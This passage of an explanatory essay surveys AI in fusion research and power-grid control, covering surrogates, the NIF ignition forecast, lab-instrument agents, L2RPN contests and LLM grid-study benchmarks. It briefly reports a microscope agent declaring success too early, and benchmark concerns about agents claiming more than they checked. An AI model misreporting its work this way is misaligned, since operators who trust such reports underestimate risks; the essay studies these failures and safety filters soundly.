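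The clearest benefit so far is convenience. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *With AI alliance, Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level* describes the software the company's physicists used before TORAX as a patchwork of projects and programming languages. A manager at the company says TORAX has saved "countless hours" of setting up simulations. Neither company is neutral, since Google has invested in CFS and agreed to buy 200 megawatts from its first power plant.

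DeepMind's partnership with CFS is about how to operate SPARC, so SPARC is not an example of AI designing a tokamak. According to Commercial Fusion's *DeepMind and CFS announce research partnership*, DeepMind's role does not extend to altering the machine's core design, for which CFS had already used extensive conventional modelling.

TORAX also has not been tested against the plasma it is supposed to predict. Citrin and colleagues checked it against RAPTOR, an established code, and the two agreed, but both could share the same wrong assumption. In October 2025, DeepMind described validation against data from past tokamaks as future work. Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025) put SPARC's full start-up in late 2026 or early 2027, so the plans have not been tested on the machine itself.

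Small errors in a simulator matter more when a search covers millions of plans. Suppose that 1,000 plans are equally good and that the simulator's errors vary randomly between them, with a standard deviation of 5%. The plan that looks best will seem about 16% better than average, only because it has the largest error in its favor. With a million plans, this false advantage grows to about 24%. Rerunning the leading candidates in a more accurate code removes much of it, provided the two codes don't share the error.

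A digital twin is a computer model of one machine that its owners update with sensor data. It could in principle correct a simulator as results arrive. In January 2026, Commonwealth Fusion Systems presented a digital twin of SPARC that uses software from NVIDIA and Siemens. Until SPARC makes a plasma, the twin can track the hardware but has no plasma data to learn from.

The EXL-50U team made a similar update by hand, rescaling a simulated height signal to match past pulses. The corrections made the simulator more realistic without showing why it had been wrong. The cause could have been the sensors, the metal walls or the plasma, and each would require a different correction on the next pulse.

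### Stellarator design

AI has more scope in the design of stellarators than of tokamaks, because much of a stellarator's performance depends on the shape of its coils. A tokamak team can try a different plasma shape on the next pulse, but once a stellarator is built, its operators can change the currents in the coils but not the coils themselves.

Designers usually search first for a plasma shape whose magnetic field would confine particles well, and then for coils that could produce that field without being too contorted or too close together to build. Describing the shape may take dozens of numbers or more. Calculating the field for one candidate is fairly quick, but estimating turbulence or the loss of fast particles takes much longer. A surrogate model could make those estimates for every candidate, and designers could then use the slow codes only to check the best ones. The surrogate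 could also reject a good design by mistake, and the team wouldn't find out unless it checked some of the rejects.

Machine learning still supplements the conventional optimisation used to design Wendelstein 7-X. In 2022, the physicists Matt Landreman and Elizabeth Paul used conventional optimisation to find magnetic fields with an almost perfect form of a symmetry that keeps particles confined. Researchers who want to try learned methods can generate as many simulated designs as their computing power allows, and in 2025 the German company Proxima Fusion released a large open collection for this purpose. Experimental data are much scarcer, because few stellarators exist and each provides data on only a small family of shapes.

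### The forecast before the ignition shot

The most famous machine-learning prediction in fusion concerns the December 2022 laser shot at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), the first to achieve ignition, or a Q above 1. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs NIF, published a paper about the model in *Science* in August 2025. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reports that the model gave the shot a 74% chance of ignition.

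The figure that the laboratory's leaders saw before the shot was lower. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*, the team completed its analysis in late November and presented it a few days before the experiment. Different accounts of the work give different probabilities:

| Account | Record 2021 shot | December 2022 shot |
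|---|---|---|
| Laboratory article on the forecast | 17.3% | 50.2% |
| Team's slides from November 2023 | 7% | 48% |
| *Science* paper, as reported by Gizmodo | Not given | 74% |

Kelli Humbird, one of the scientists, told Gizmodo that later changes to the model's physics had improved its predictions "from 50 to 70%". The 74% is therefore probably a recalculation made after the result was known. The changes may well have been justified, but a forecast revised after the result is weaker evidence than one made before it.

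The data came from a small number of experiments and a large number of simulations. In August 2021, a shot had released 1.35 megajoules of fusion energy. Repeats of the same design showed how sensitive it was to small defects in the fuel capsule and variations in the laser. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiment*, explain how the team turned these differences into a forecast:

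1. They ran about 30,000 simulations of the imploding capsule, varying eight inputs such as the evenness of the X-rays that compress it and the amount of capsule material that mixes into the fuel.
2. They trained a neural network to copy the simulations, because the next step needed about a million calculations.
3. For the 2021 shot and three repeats, they worked backwards from the measurements to the flaws that would explain them, and combined the results into one statistical description of what tends to go wrong.
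4. They ran a few dozen simulations of the new design and used them to adapt the network, a technique called transfer learning. A new set of 30,000 would have taken too long, since they might have only two weeks before a shot.
5. They applied the same distribution of flaws to the new design and counted how often it still ignited.

With $M$ sets of flaws $u_j$ drawn at random, the last step amounts to

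$$P(\text{ignition}) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\bigl[Y(u_j) > E\bigr]$$

where $Y$ is the predicted fusion energy, $E$ is the laser energy, and the bracket counts 1 if the capsule ignites and 0 if it doesn't. The forecast assumes that the new design would suffer the same kinds of flaws as the old one.

The shot released 2.3 times as much energy as the 2021 record, within the team's expected range of two to three times. Still, ignition would be only twice as likely under a forecast of 50% as under one of 25%, so it is weak evidence for the higher forecast. As Humbird said in the laboratory's article, "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". Later shots are a better test, and Kustowski and colleagues report that those with the same laser energy agreed with the model's predictions. Such tests accumulate slowly, because there are only about ten full-scale shots with deuterium-tritium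 fuel a year, according to the slides. Humbird told Gizmodo in 2025 that NIF could make a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year.

Annie Kritcher's team created the design, using conventional simulations to work out that a thicker capsule would make good use of a more powerful laser pulse. The machine-learning team then estimated how well the design would tolerate real-world flaws, which the usual design simulations could not do.

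### Agents that write controllers and run instruments

LLM agents take on more of the research process than a surrogate does, because they can write a program, test it and decide what to try next. Li and colleagues' system, Praxist, produced the slightly improved controller for a simulated MAST-U plasma described earlier. Its agents work in generations. Before writing any code, each agent commits to an idea and to the result that would count for or against it. An external program scores the finished work. Other agents then sort the findings by how well the evidence supports them and decide which lines of research the next generation should continue, check or drop.

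Praxist has done well on tasks that a computer can score. On 75 machine-learning tasks from a standard benchmark, it won 60 medals, while Anthropic's Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.8, won 55. Praxist's model costs were about $3,000, compared with $38,000 for Claude Code. In tokamak control, Praxist led on survival but, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, not on precision over the whole run. A simulator did the scoring, so the agents could discover only what works in the simulator.

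Laboratory instruments are harder to operate because an action can change something nobody can see. A scanning tunnelling microscope images individual atoms by moving a sharp metal tip just above a surface and measuring the current across the gap. Operators first have to "condition" the tip by tapping it on the surface or applying voltage pulses, without knowing whether each attempt will sharpen or blunt it. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught LLM agents to condition tips much as they would teach an apprentice.

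After this training, the agents twice completed the task from a starting prompt alone. The first run took 71 minutes with a tip the researchers had deliberately spoiled, and the agent chose a setting ten times gentler than the one it had been taught. The second run used a different language model and tip, and took 116 minutes. A human expert confirmed both results from the images. A smaller, cheaper model failed when given the second run's prompt.

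Other runs went less smoothly:

| Hidden problem | What the agent did | What the human operator did |
|---|---|---|
| Bent tip | Reported success too early, then suggested a second point on the tip as the cause | Rejected the first report, later took over and also failed |
| Dirty area of the sample | Stopped after 222 minutes and suggested replacing or reshaping the tip | Rotated the sample by hand, after which the agent finished in 29 minutes |
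| Jammed positioning motor | Guessed that the tip had left the crystal and ordered larger movements | Disclosed the jam and raised the motor's voltage |

The researchers had bent the first tip themselves, and Cheng and colleagues caution that the measurements may not have been enough to identify the problem. The jam is more revealing. In one stretch, the agent ordered 6,000 motor steps, but the tip moved only about 6.5 nanometres, the width of a few dozen atoms. The agent eventually recognised that the number of steps ordered did not show how far the tip had moved. It could not raise the voltage itself because the researchers had disabled that control for safety.

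A trapped-ion experiment holds charged atoms in electric fields and manipulates them with lasers. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a few high-level instructions, and it wrote and ran a complete set of calibration programs. It needed more specific help to build a control loop that cancelled magnetic interference from the mains electricity. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent knew enough physics but had trouble recognising when to look at a problem differently. The agents that faced the bent tip and the jammed motor had similar trouble, since both kept working from a mistaken picture of the apparatus.

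Wang and colleagues also put a filter between the agent and the hardware. The filter ran each program in a simulator, blocked any command outside the operators' limits, and referred uncertain cases to a person. The agent had no connection to the oven that supplies atoms to the trap. This setup is the third level of delegation, action within revocable limits.

The filter would be hard to use on a tokamak because its simulator uses one fixed result for every measurement, so it checks only one path through the program. Ten yes-or-no measurements can create 1,024 paths, and the filter rejects programs when it detects this kind of branching. A plasma controller responds to measurements thousands of times a second, so checking one path would reveal very little about what it might do. DIII-D's control software limits each command as it is sent, which doesn't require predicting the path.

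### Whether accurate prediction is understanding

Suppose that heat in a plasma doesn't flow at all until the temperature gradient $g$ reaches 4, in some convenient unit, and that the flow then increases in proportion to the excess:

$$q = \begin{cases} 0 & g \le 4\\ 2(g-4) & g > 4\end{cases}$$

Real turbulence has a threshold of this kind. A surrogate trained only on gradients between 5 and 10 could fit the data perfectly with $q = 2g - 8$. At a gradient of 3 it would predict a flow of −2, meaning that heat travels from the cold edge to the hot core. The true flow is zero. Van de Plassche and Citrin were able to build the existence of a threshold into the training of QLKNN because physicists already knew about it.

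Philosophers of science disagree about what the surrogate lacks. In the mid-twentieth century, Carl Hempel argued that explaining an event and predicting it have the same logical form, since both derive the event from general laws and particular conditions. A well-known objection is that we can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. The surrogate doesn't even meet Hempel's standard, because its formula is a pattern that holds between 5 and 10, not a general law.

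In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward ties explanation to questions about what would have happened if things had been different, which makes understanding a matter of degree. The surrogate correctly predicts what would happen if the gradient were 7 instead of 6, but not if it were 3. Woodward's test suits engineers because choosing a design means asking such questions. It also explains why a high score on held-out examples can mislead if those examples come from the same range as the training data.

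In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), Henk de Regt argues that understanding is a skill scientists have, and that a theory is intelligible to them when they can see its characteristic consequences without doing an exact calculation. For example, a physicist who knows about the threshold can say at once that a gentle gradient will drive no turbulent heat transport. On this view, an accurate surrogate could help physicists understand without having any understanding itself. Whether it does may depend on the person, since a specialist might see consequences that a colleague from another field would miss.

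The formula $2g - 8$ in the example above is fully transparent, and it still fails at 3. This suggests that opacity isn't the basic problem, although the fact that nobody can read a neural network is often treated as the main obstacle. Conventional computer simulations are opaque too. Paul Humphreys had them in mind when he introduced the term "epistemic opacity" for a process whose relevant steps a person can't fully know, and no physicist can follow every calculation in a long QuaLiKiz run.

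Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents limits understanding. An opaque model can help people understand a phenomenon if other research supports that connection. This fits the surrogate well, since its evidence covers only gradients from 5 to 10. But opacity still matters in practice. Anyone can plot a line with one input and see where the data end, but with 15 inputs, a plasma can fall outside the training data even though each measurement looks ordinary by itself. An unreadable network gives a physicist few clues that this has happened.

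The ignition forecast gave physicists more understanding than a probability alone would have, because its network had inputs with physical meanings, such as uneven X-rays and mixing. The team could therefore ask which flaws had spoiled earlier shots. Brian Spears, one of the team's leaders, said that the new design "shrugs off lots of things that looked damaging to previous designs". Physicists can test that claim by introducing one of those flaws on purpose. A network trained to predict energy directly from laser settings might have produced the same probability without suggesting such an experiment. The understanding belongs to the physicists, who chose the inputs and knew what they meant.

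Some researchers think that an AI system could itself eventually understand the science. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Mario Krenn and colleagues proposed that an AI system has understood something if it can pass that understanding on to a human expert. This test is practical, but a fluent explanation can be wrong. For example, the microscope agent's suggestion that the tip had a second point was plausible, and only someone who knew about the bend could have corrected it.

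### Equations and proofs that people can check

AI can sometimes produce a result that people can check without trusting the system that found it. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a neural network on 30 years of movements of the Sun, planets and large moons. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on the forces that the network had learned. The search found Newton's law of gravitation:

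$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Anyone can test this formula on a comet that was not in the data, or use it to work out that doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. With the network alone, there was no guarantee that predictions would hold beyond the orbits in its training data. The researchers gave the network a great deal of help, including Newton's second and third laws of motion, and they knew which answer they hoped to find.

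This method is less promising for fusion in one respect. Physicists already have good basic equations for a plasma but have difficulty working out what those equations imply when turbulence develops, and there may be no short formula for the result. A search could still find a useful approximation, such as the threshold in the earlier example, which physicists could then try to explain.

A proof can be checked in the same way, whoever or whatever found it. Take a stretched plasma that drifts vertically at a rate $\gamma$, and suppose that the coils can push it back at a speed of at most $U$. If $u$ is the push that the controller chooses, the height $z$ changes according to

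$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \gamma z - u, \qquad |u| \le U$$

Once $z$ is greater than $U/\gamma$, the right-hand side is positive even at full power, so the plasma keeps moving away and no controller can recover it. With a drift rate of 10 per second and a maximum push of half a metre per second, this limit is 5 centimetres from the centre. Doubling the drift rate halves that distance.

An AI system might propose this result, and a person can verify it in a minute. For proofs thousands of lines long, proof-checking software can confirm each step. A surrogate trained only on small displacements could predict all of them correctly without revealing the 5-centimetre limit. However, the proof applies only to the equation. Real coils take time to reach full power, so an actual plasma would be lost at a smaller displacement, which engineers would have to measure.

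## Simulation studies of AI running power grids

Researchers test new grid controllers on simulated grids because a failed test on a real one could black out a region, whereas a tokamak team that loses a plasma can try again on the next pulse. The best-known tests are the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) contests. RTE, which operates France's high-voltage grid, created them to encourage research on grid control, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020).

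### The L2RPN task

An L2RPN entry is a program that acts as the control-room operator. Every five simulated minutes, it receives the state of the grid and either acts or does nothing. The simulator then calculates the new power flows. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, and its power shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn. The run ends as soon as any customer loses supply.

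The program can change the output of power plants, which costs money in fuel and compensation. It can also reroute power by switching, which costs almost nothing. In these simulated grids, each substation has two busbars, metal bars that join lines, generators and customers together. Moving some of the connections to the other bar changes the routes open to the power and can relieve an overloaded line. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, give the number of possible arrangements for a substation with $n_L$ lines, $n_G$ generators and $n_D$ groups of customers:

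$$N = 2^{\,n_L+n_G+n_D-1} - 2^{\,n_G+n_D} - 1$$

A substation with four lines, two generators and one group of customers allows 64 − 8 − 1 = 55 arrangements. The first term counts the ways to divide the connections between two identical busbars, and the other terms mainly remove arrangements that would leave a generator or customer without a line. The largest substations in the test grids have more than 65,000 arrangements.

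The autumn 2020 contest attracted over 300 participants. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a choice of more than 70,000 switching actions, plus continuous adjustments to power plants. The contest had two tracks. In the robustness track, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the adaptability track, the share of renewable energy varied, and entrants didn't know the test values beforehand.

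Each entry had to run the grid for 24 separate test weeks. For each week, an entry scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for doing no better than a program that never acted, and 80 for completing the week. Up to 20 more points were available for reducing operating costs, but no entry earned any. An entry that completed every week would have averaged at least 80.

### The winning methods

Reinforcement learning achieved the best results as early as the 2019 contest, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), but that contest used a grid of only 20 lines and ten test scenarios.

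A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks in autumn 2020, with 59.3 points for robustness and 51.1 for adaptability. Its researchers had no background in power systems. They first used simple expert rules to cut the list of actions to 1,000, then trained a neural network to choose among them. Finally, they improved the network with a genetic algorithm, which added about 10 points.

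A program with no learned component came second in the adaptability track, with 49.3 points. It tried about 200 promising switching actions in the simulator and used the results to choose one. A similar program came fifth in the robustness track, with 41.4 points to Baidu's 59.3. Learning therefore made a large difference in the robustness track but little in the adaptability track, though the teams also differed in computing power and skill.

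Marot and colleagues describe some of the Baidu program's moves as seemingly superhuman. But the leaderboards compared programs only with one another, and the best ones still failed often. Nine of the 24 robustness weeks went unfinished, almost all of them in winter, when demand was higher. In the adaptability track, all seven unfinished weeks had a high share of renewables, in some cases 32%, slightly above the 10–30% range in the training data.

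### Why most winners kept a physics solver

All of the top ten teams in each track, including those with learned controllers, simulated their proposed actions before choosing one. A physics solver can predict the immediate effect of switching without any training data. Even a simple approximation is useful. If line $e$ opens, the flow on another line $\ell$ becomes roughly

$$f_\ell^{\text{new}} = f_\ell + L_{\ell e}\,f_e$$

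where $L_{\ell e}$ is the share of the lost flow that moves to line $\ell$. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 MW carries 80 MW, and half of a neighbour's 60 MW would move to it. Opening the neighbour would raise the flow to 110 MW and overload the line. A neural network might learn this from examples, but a small error near the limit could cause a blackout.

The solver needs a separate calculation for every option. Assuming each calculation takes 10 milliseconds, testing 70,000 actions would take almost 12 minutes, more than twice the time between decisions. Testing every pair of actions would take most of a year. A learned controller can pick a few dozen candidates almost instantly for the solver to check.

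Learning can also help with delayed consequences. Switching may relieve a line now but leave the grid badly arranged for the evening peak. The contest's solver showed the effect of one action at a time and couldn't predict future faults, but a network trained on many simulated years could learn which arrangements tended to lead to problems.

The contest makes the solver look more reliable than it would be in a control room. Programs received the complete state of the grid at every step, and the solver they used to check their actions had the same physics as the simulator used for scoring. On a real grid, a faulty sensor or an outdated line rating could let a bad action pass the solver's check.

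### Searching further ahead

Later entrants extended the search to sequences of actions. A program inspired by AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's system for board games, won the 2022 contest. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences and spends more time on the promising ones. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) reported that the best programs still failed in over 30% of L2RPN test scenarios.

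*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) compared several methods on a small grid with 14 substations. Each run could last up to 8,064 steps, or 28 days. PPO in the table stands for proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update changes the controller.

| Method | Average share of the 28 days survived |
|---|---|
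| Deep Q-learning | 1.1% |
| No action at all | 10.5% |
| PPO, changing plant output | 20.7% |
| PPO, switching | 40.3% |
| PPO, switching, with staged training | 51.2% |
| PPO with added operating rules and tuning | 91.8% |
| Tree search, original reward | 92.8% |
| Tree search, reward for survival only | 98.4% |

One learned controller did much worse than doing nothing. The largest improvements came with expert rules or a search through the simulator, and Zetto and colleagues conclude that pure reinforcement learning is not sufficient. A search with no learned guidance still kept the grid running about 90% of the time. The best figure, 98.4%, is the average share of the month survived, not the share of months without a blackout. If failed runs ended halfway through on average, about one month in 32 would have a blackout. The simulated grid was also far smaller than a real one.

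Methods without learning have remained competitive. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller with no learned decision rule that competed in the 2026 contest held by the AI4RealNet project. The controller uses approximate equations and conventional optimisation to propose actions, simulates each one over the next ten minutes, and chooses the one with the best combination of line loading, wasted renewable energy and cost. On a grid with 118 substations, it completed 189 of 208 test scenarios (91%) and finished among the top five entries. This result can't be compared directly with the 30% failure rate from 2023, because the scenarios and rules were different.

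Part of the controller's method works only in this contest. The simulated opponent cancels an attack if any of the lines it could target in that region is already out of service, so the controller keeps one such line disconnected in each region when the grid is lightly loaded. Krame Kadurha and colleagues describe this policy as specific to the benchmark. On a real grid, a storm could still damage the region's other lines, and the grid would have less spare capacity because of the disconnected one.

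This case also shows that exploiting a simulator's rules doesn't require machine learning. Here, people found the loophole and wrote the policy themselves.

L2RPN entrants had used different inputs and small, hand-picked sets of actions, which made their methods hard to compare. Partly for this reason, Marchesini and colleagues, including engineers from grid operators in France, Germany and Britain, built RL2Grid, which has 39 standard tasks. Every learning method they tested improved greatly when they added two habits of human operators, leaving a healthy grid alone and restoring its usual layout. They call more realistic simulators a "necessary next step" before deployment.

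### Language models that look for dangerous faults

Researchers usually test LLM agents on a slower part of the job, the studies engineers do to find weaknesses in a grid and plan a response. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated grid with 39 connection points and 46 lines and transformers that could fail, which makes 1,035 possible pairs of simultaneous failures. Each agent could check only 80 of these pairs with an exact calculation and had to report the 20 most dangerous. It could also propose changes to power plants to reduce the danger.

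Agents had tools to rank the pairs by approximate measures of risk, check selected pairs and submit the final report. A hidden program then calculated the true answer and gave credit only for dangerous pairs that the agent had both checked and reported. The table shows averages over eight versions of the grid with different demand and generation.

| Method | Pairs checked | Share of the 20 worst found | Share found and reported |
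|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: check the most heavily loaded lines | 80 | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Random choice | 80 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Command-R | 19 | 13.1% | 1.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The fixed rule did best, although every language model could use the tool that produces the rule's ranking. GPT-5.5 could have matched the rule by checking the first 80 pairs in that ranking. GPT-5.5's results also varied widely between versions of the grid. Qwen3.5 followed a less useful ranking and did about as well as chance.

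Of the other two models, Mistral-Nemo stopped early, with most of its checks unused, and sometimes asked for the same check twice. Command-R found some dangerous pairs but submitted a report in only one of the eight cases. None of the four language models tried to reduce the danger, whereas a scripted program that adjusted power plants lowered the average severity of the worst cases by about 8%.

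Mylonas and colleagues were especially concerned about agents that claim more than they have checked, such as calling a grid secure without a calculation to support it. The scoring gives no credit for unchecked claims, and a scripted agent that reported 20 pairs without checking any scored zero. The language models had run a calculation for every pair they reported, but their reports left out most of the worst cases. A control-room operator who took such a report as complete would underestimate the risk to the grid.

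The test is a small pilot that ignores voltage problems, and a computer could easily check all 1,035 pairs on a grid of this size. The limit of 80 represents the constraint on real grids, where the combinations run into the millions. Newer language models may do better, but they should have to beat the simple rule before their results count as a reason to use them.

### Handing the calculation to a solver

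Stopping the language model from calculating at all is a stricter safeguard than checking a claim with a solver. In *Grid-Agent* (2025), for example, a language model plans how to correct a fault, and other parts of the system test the plan with a power-flow solver on a copy of the grid. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general rule that an agent should report a number only if a trusted tool produced it and the number passed a check. The paper compares agents that follow this rule with language models that answered alone.

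One task was to schedule electric-car charging at a site with a limit of 50 kW. Over 20 days of real charging data, a conventional optimiser left an average of 28 kWh a day undelivered, because the site couldn't supply everyone in time. Working alone, GPT-4o left 209 kWh undelivered and Claude Sonnet 4.6 left 265. GPT-4o's average peak was 77 kW, which exceeded the limit. When the same models passed the problem to the optimiser, they reproduced its result exactly.

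The optimiser did the calculation behind that match, so the test measured only whether the language model could extract the right information from a written request, call the tool and report the answer without changing it. The model did so every time. The agent took about 30 seconds and the optimiser alone took less than one, so the extra time is worthwhile only for someone who wants to ask in ordinary language.

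The gap was wider for power-flow calculations, and it grew with the size of the grid. Without a solver, GPT-5.5's estimates of the flow on each line were off by an average of 3.1 MW on the smallest grid, which had 14 connection points, and by 99 MW on a grid with 118. With a solver, the average error was about 0.0025 MW on both grids.

Repairing a fault is harder, because the agent has to choose what to try. Rojas and colleagues tested 39 cases, such as overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits. An agent that could run a solver after each attempt fully repaired 17 cases and reduced total violations from 497 to 237. A model without a solver repaired three and reduced the total to 475. But the model without a solver had only one attempt at each case, while the agent had up to 50 rounds of changes, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the solver from the benefit of trying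 again. The agent repaired 62% of cases on the smallest grid and 23% on the largest, which had 57 connection points.

The rule offers much less protection when no solver exists. When a language model forecast the output of wind turbines, the software could check only that the model returned the right number of values and that each was physically possible, so a badly wrong forecast can pass. No combination of model and prompt was best at every time range, and a prompt that improved Gemini 3 Flash's 48-hour forecasts made its three-hour forecasts about three times worse.

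### Several AI users on one grid

In all of these studies, a single program controls the grid, whereas a real grid has many companies making decisions that affect one another. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues, 2025) explores these interactions in a simplified economic game. It is a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, and has not been formally peer reviewed.

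The game has two types of player. Generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators choose how much to take on behalf of groups of customers. In slightly simplified form, the payoff of a generator that produces $P_i$ is

$$u_i = -(\alpha_i P_i^2 + \beta_i P_i) - \lambda\,\bigl|\,\text{consumption} + \text{losses} - \text{production}\,\bigr|$$

Each generator bears the cost of producing its power and a large penalty for any imbalance on the whole grid. Aggregators share the same penalty but gain from the power their customers use. Overall performance is the customers' total benefit minus the generators' costs and the imbalance penalty, counted once.

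At each turn, the game picks one player at random to reconsider its choice, unless a communication fault has cut that player off. The player usually picks the best action but sometimes picks a worse one. The probability of choosing action $a$ is

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{T u(b)}}$$

where the sum covers all the actions it can consider, and a higher $T$ makes mistakes rarer. Players without AI could consider only actions close to their current one. Players with AI could consider every possible action.

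Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 turns for each level of adoption. With one AI player of each type, performance improved slowly. With three, it rose quickly to the best level and stayed there. The paper's text gives six for this stable case, but its graphs show three. With six, ten or twelve, performance rose even faster, but a growing number of runs then fell to a much lower level. In the original version of the game, in which every player could consider every action, runs that fell that far never recovered.

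The cause was the wider choice of actions, combined with the small chance of choosing each bad one. As an invented example, suppose that each bad action is $e^{-8}$ times (about 0.03%) as likely as the good one. A player with nine bad options makes a mistake about 0.3% of the time, and a player with 99 about 3.2%. A wider choice also allows larger mistakes. A player limited to nearby actions can change its power only slightly, and others can compensate, but a player with no such limit can unbalance the whole grid in one turn.

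The paper tested three other advantages of AI: more frequent decisions, fewer communication faults, and a greater tendency to choose the best action. None caused a similar fall in performance. Performance suffered only when there were enough AI players, their choice of actions was unrestricted, and clearly bad decisions remained possible. Restricting the AI players to nearby actions kept the system stable, but performance was lower than in the best runs with a few unrestricted players.

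The "AI" in this study is little more than a player with more options, and the game has no power lines that could overload. The researchers also couldn't fully reproduce the results of the earlier game they built on. Their main runs changed one advantage at a time, so they don't show what happens when an AI player has both more options and better judgement, which is presumably what a company would pay for. The study is weak evidence about how often real AI systems would destabilise a grid, but better evidence for limiting how much any one controller can change at once, because that limit works even if nobody knows why the controller made a mistake.

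### How many trials reliability takes

Grids need far higher reliability than any of these tests could demonstrate. Two sums illustrate the difference, using invented figures.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and 99.9% of them are right. It makes an average of $200 \times 0.001 = 0.2$ errors a day, or one every five days. Most might be harmless. If a separate safety check caught 99% of the errors, one would get through about every 500 days, provided that the check didn't tend to miss the same cases as the agent. A solver that uses the same wrong data about a power line as the agent would tend to miss the same cases.

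The other sum concerns proof. Suppose a grid operator wants 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is any situation that requires it to act correctly. As with the tokamak pulses, the operator needs a run of $n$ successes that would have less than a 5% chance of happening if the true failure rate were one in 10,000:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 30{,}000$$

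A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. Completing all 24 test weeks of the 2020 contest would have shown, with the same confidence, only that a program failed in fewer than about 12% of weeks.

The trials also have to resemble real use. Thirty thousand trials on quiet afternoons would provide little evidence of how a controller would behave in an ice storm. If a grid had one serious emergency a month, it would take 2,500 years to record 30,000 of them. Pooling records from 100 such grids would reduce that to 25 years, but the grids differ, and a major software update could make the earlier trials irrelevant.

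### Rare emergencies

Simulation can easily supply the number. Thirty thousand test weeks amount to about 577 years, and Marot and colleagues gave contestants training data that often covered thousands. It is harder to know whether the simulated emergencies are the right ones, and whether they occur in the right proportions. The overall probability of failure is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{failure} \mid s)$$

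where $s$ stands for each possible situation. A good simulator can estimate $P(\text{failure} \mid s)$, the chance that the controller fails in a given situation, and engineers can run as many dangerous situations as they like. But $P(s)$, how often each situation occurs, has to come from records of weather, demand and equipment, and those records contain few extreme events.

A wrong assumption about how faults combine can greatly distort a simulation's results. Suppose each of five power plants is out of service 5% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, all five will be out together for about ten seconds a year. But if a three-day cold spell once a decade stops all five, they will be out together for an average of seven hours a year, more than 2,000 times as long. The Texas emergency of 2021 was this kind of event. A simulator that treated the failures as unrelated would almost never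 produce one, even in long runs.

Simulation can replace some real trials. It lets engineers compare controllers on identical emergencies, reject those that fail, and rehearse events that nobody would cause on purpose. A single simulated failure may reveal a flaw, if the simulator is realistic in that respect. A long run of successes is weaker evidence, because it covers only the faults that the simulator includes. Running a controller alongside real operations without letting it act, as the MAST-U team did with its networks, would expose it to real sensor errors and unplanned events. But it wouldn't show how the grid, or the people and other automatic systems on it, would respond to its commands.

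More trials can't correct an error built into the simulator. In another million runs of the 2026 contest, leaving a line out of service would still protect its region from attack, because the simulated opponent follows that rule every time.

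## What grid operators and power plants have handed over so far

Outside the simulators, grid operators mostly use AI to produce forecasts, search results and suggestions, and people or conventional programs decide what to do with them. Public announcements can make the handover look further along than it is, because companies often use much the same language for a tool in daily use, a trial with a few users and a plan.

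### Forecasts and advice on the grid

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, uses machine learning to forecast how much energy the batteries on its grid will hold. A battery's power rating doesn't show how long it can last. For example, a 100-megawatt battery with 50 megawatt-hours left can supply full power for only half an hour, so it can't run at full power through a two-hour evening peak.

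ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes this tool and a similar one for large customers that can vary their demand. Both are in use. They update every hour and look ahead two hours, a day and a week. The main forecast is the average of seven learned models, which helps most when the models make different mistakes. If each of $M$ models has a typical error of $\sigma$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error of their average is

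$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}}$$

Averaging forecasts from seven models with unrelated errors would reduce the typical error to 38% of a single model's, $\sigma$, but if the errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would still be 91%. Most of ERCOT's seven methods usually rely on decision trees, branching series of if-then tests, so they may well make similar mistakes. For some extreme weather, ERCOT adds a forecast from a neural network of a different type.

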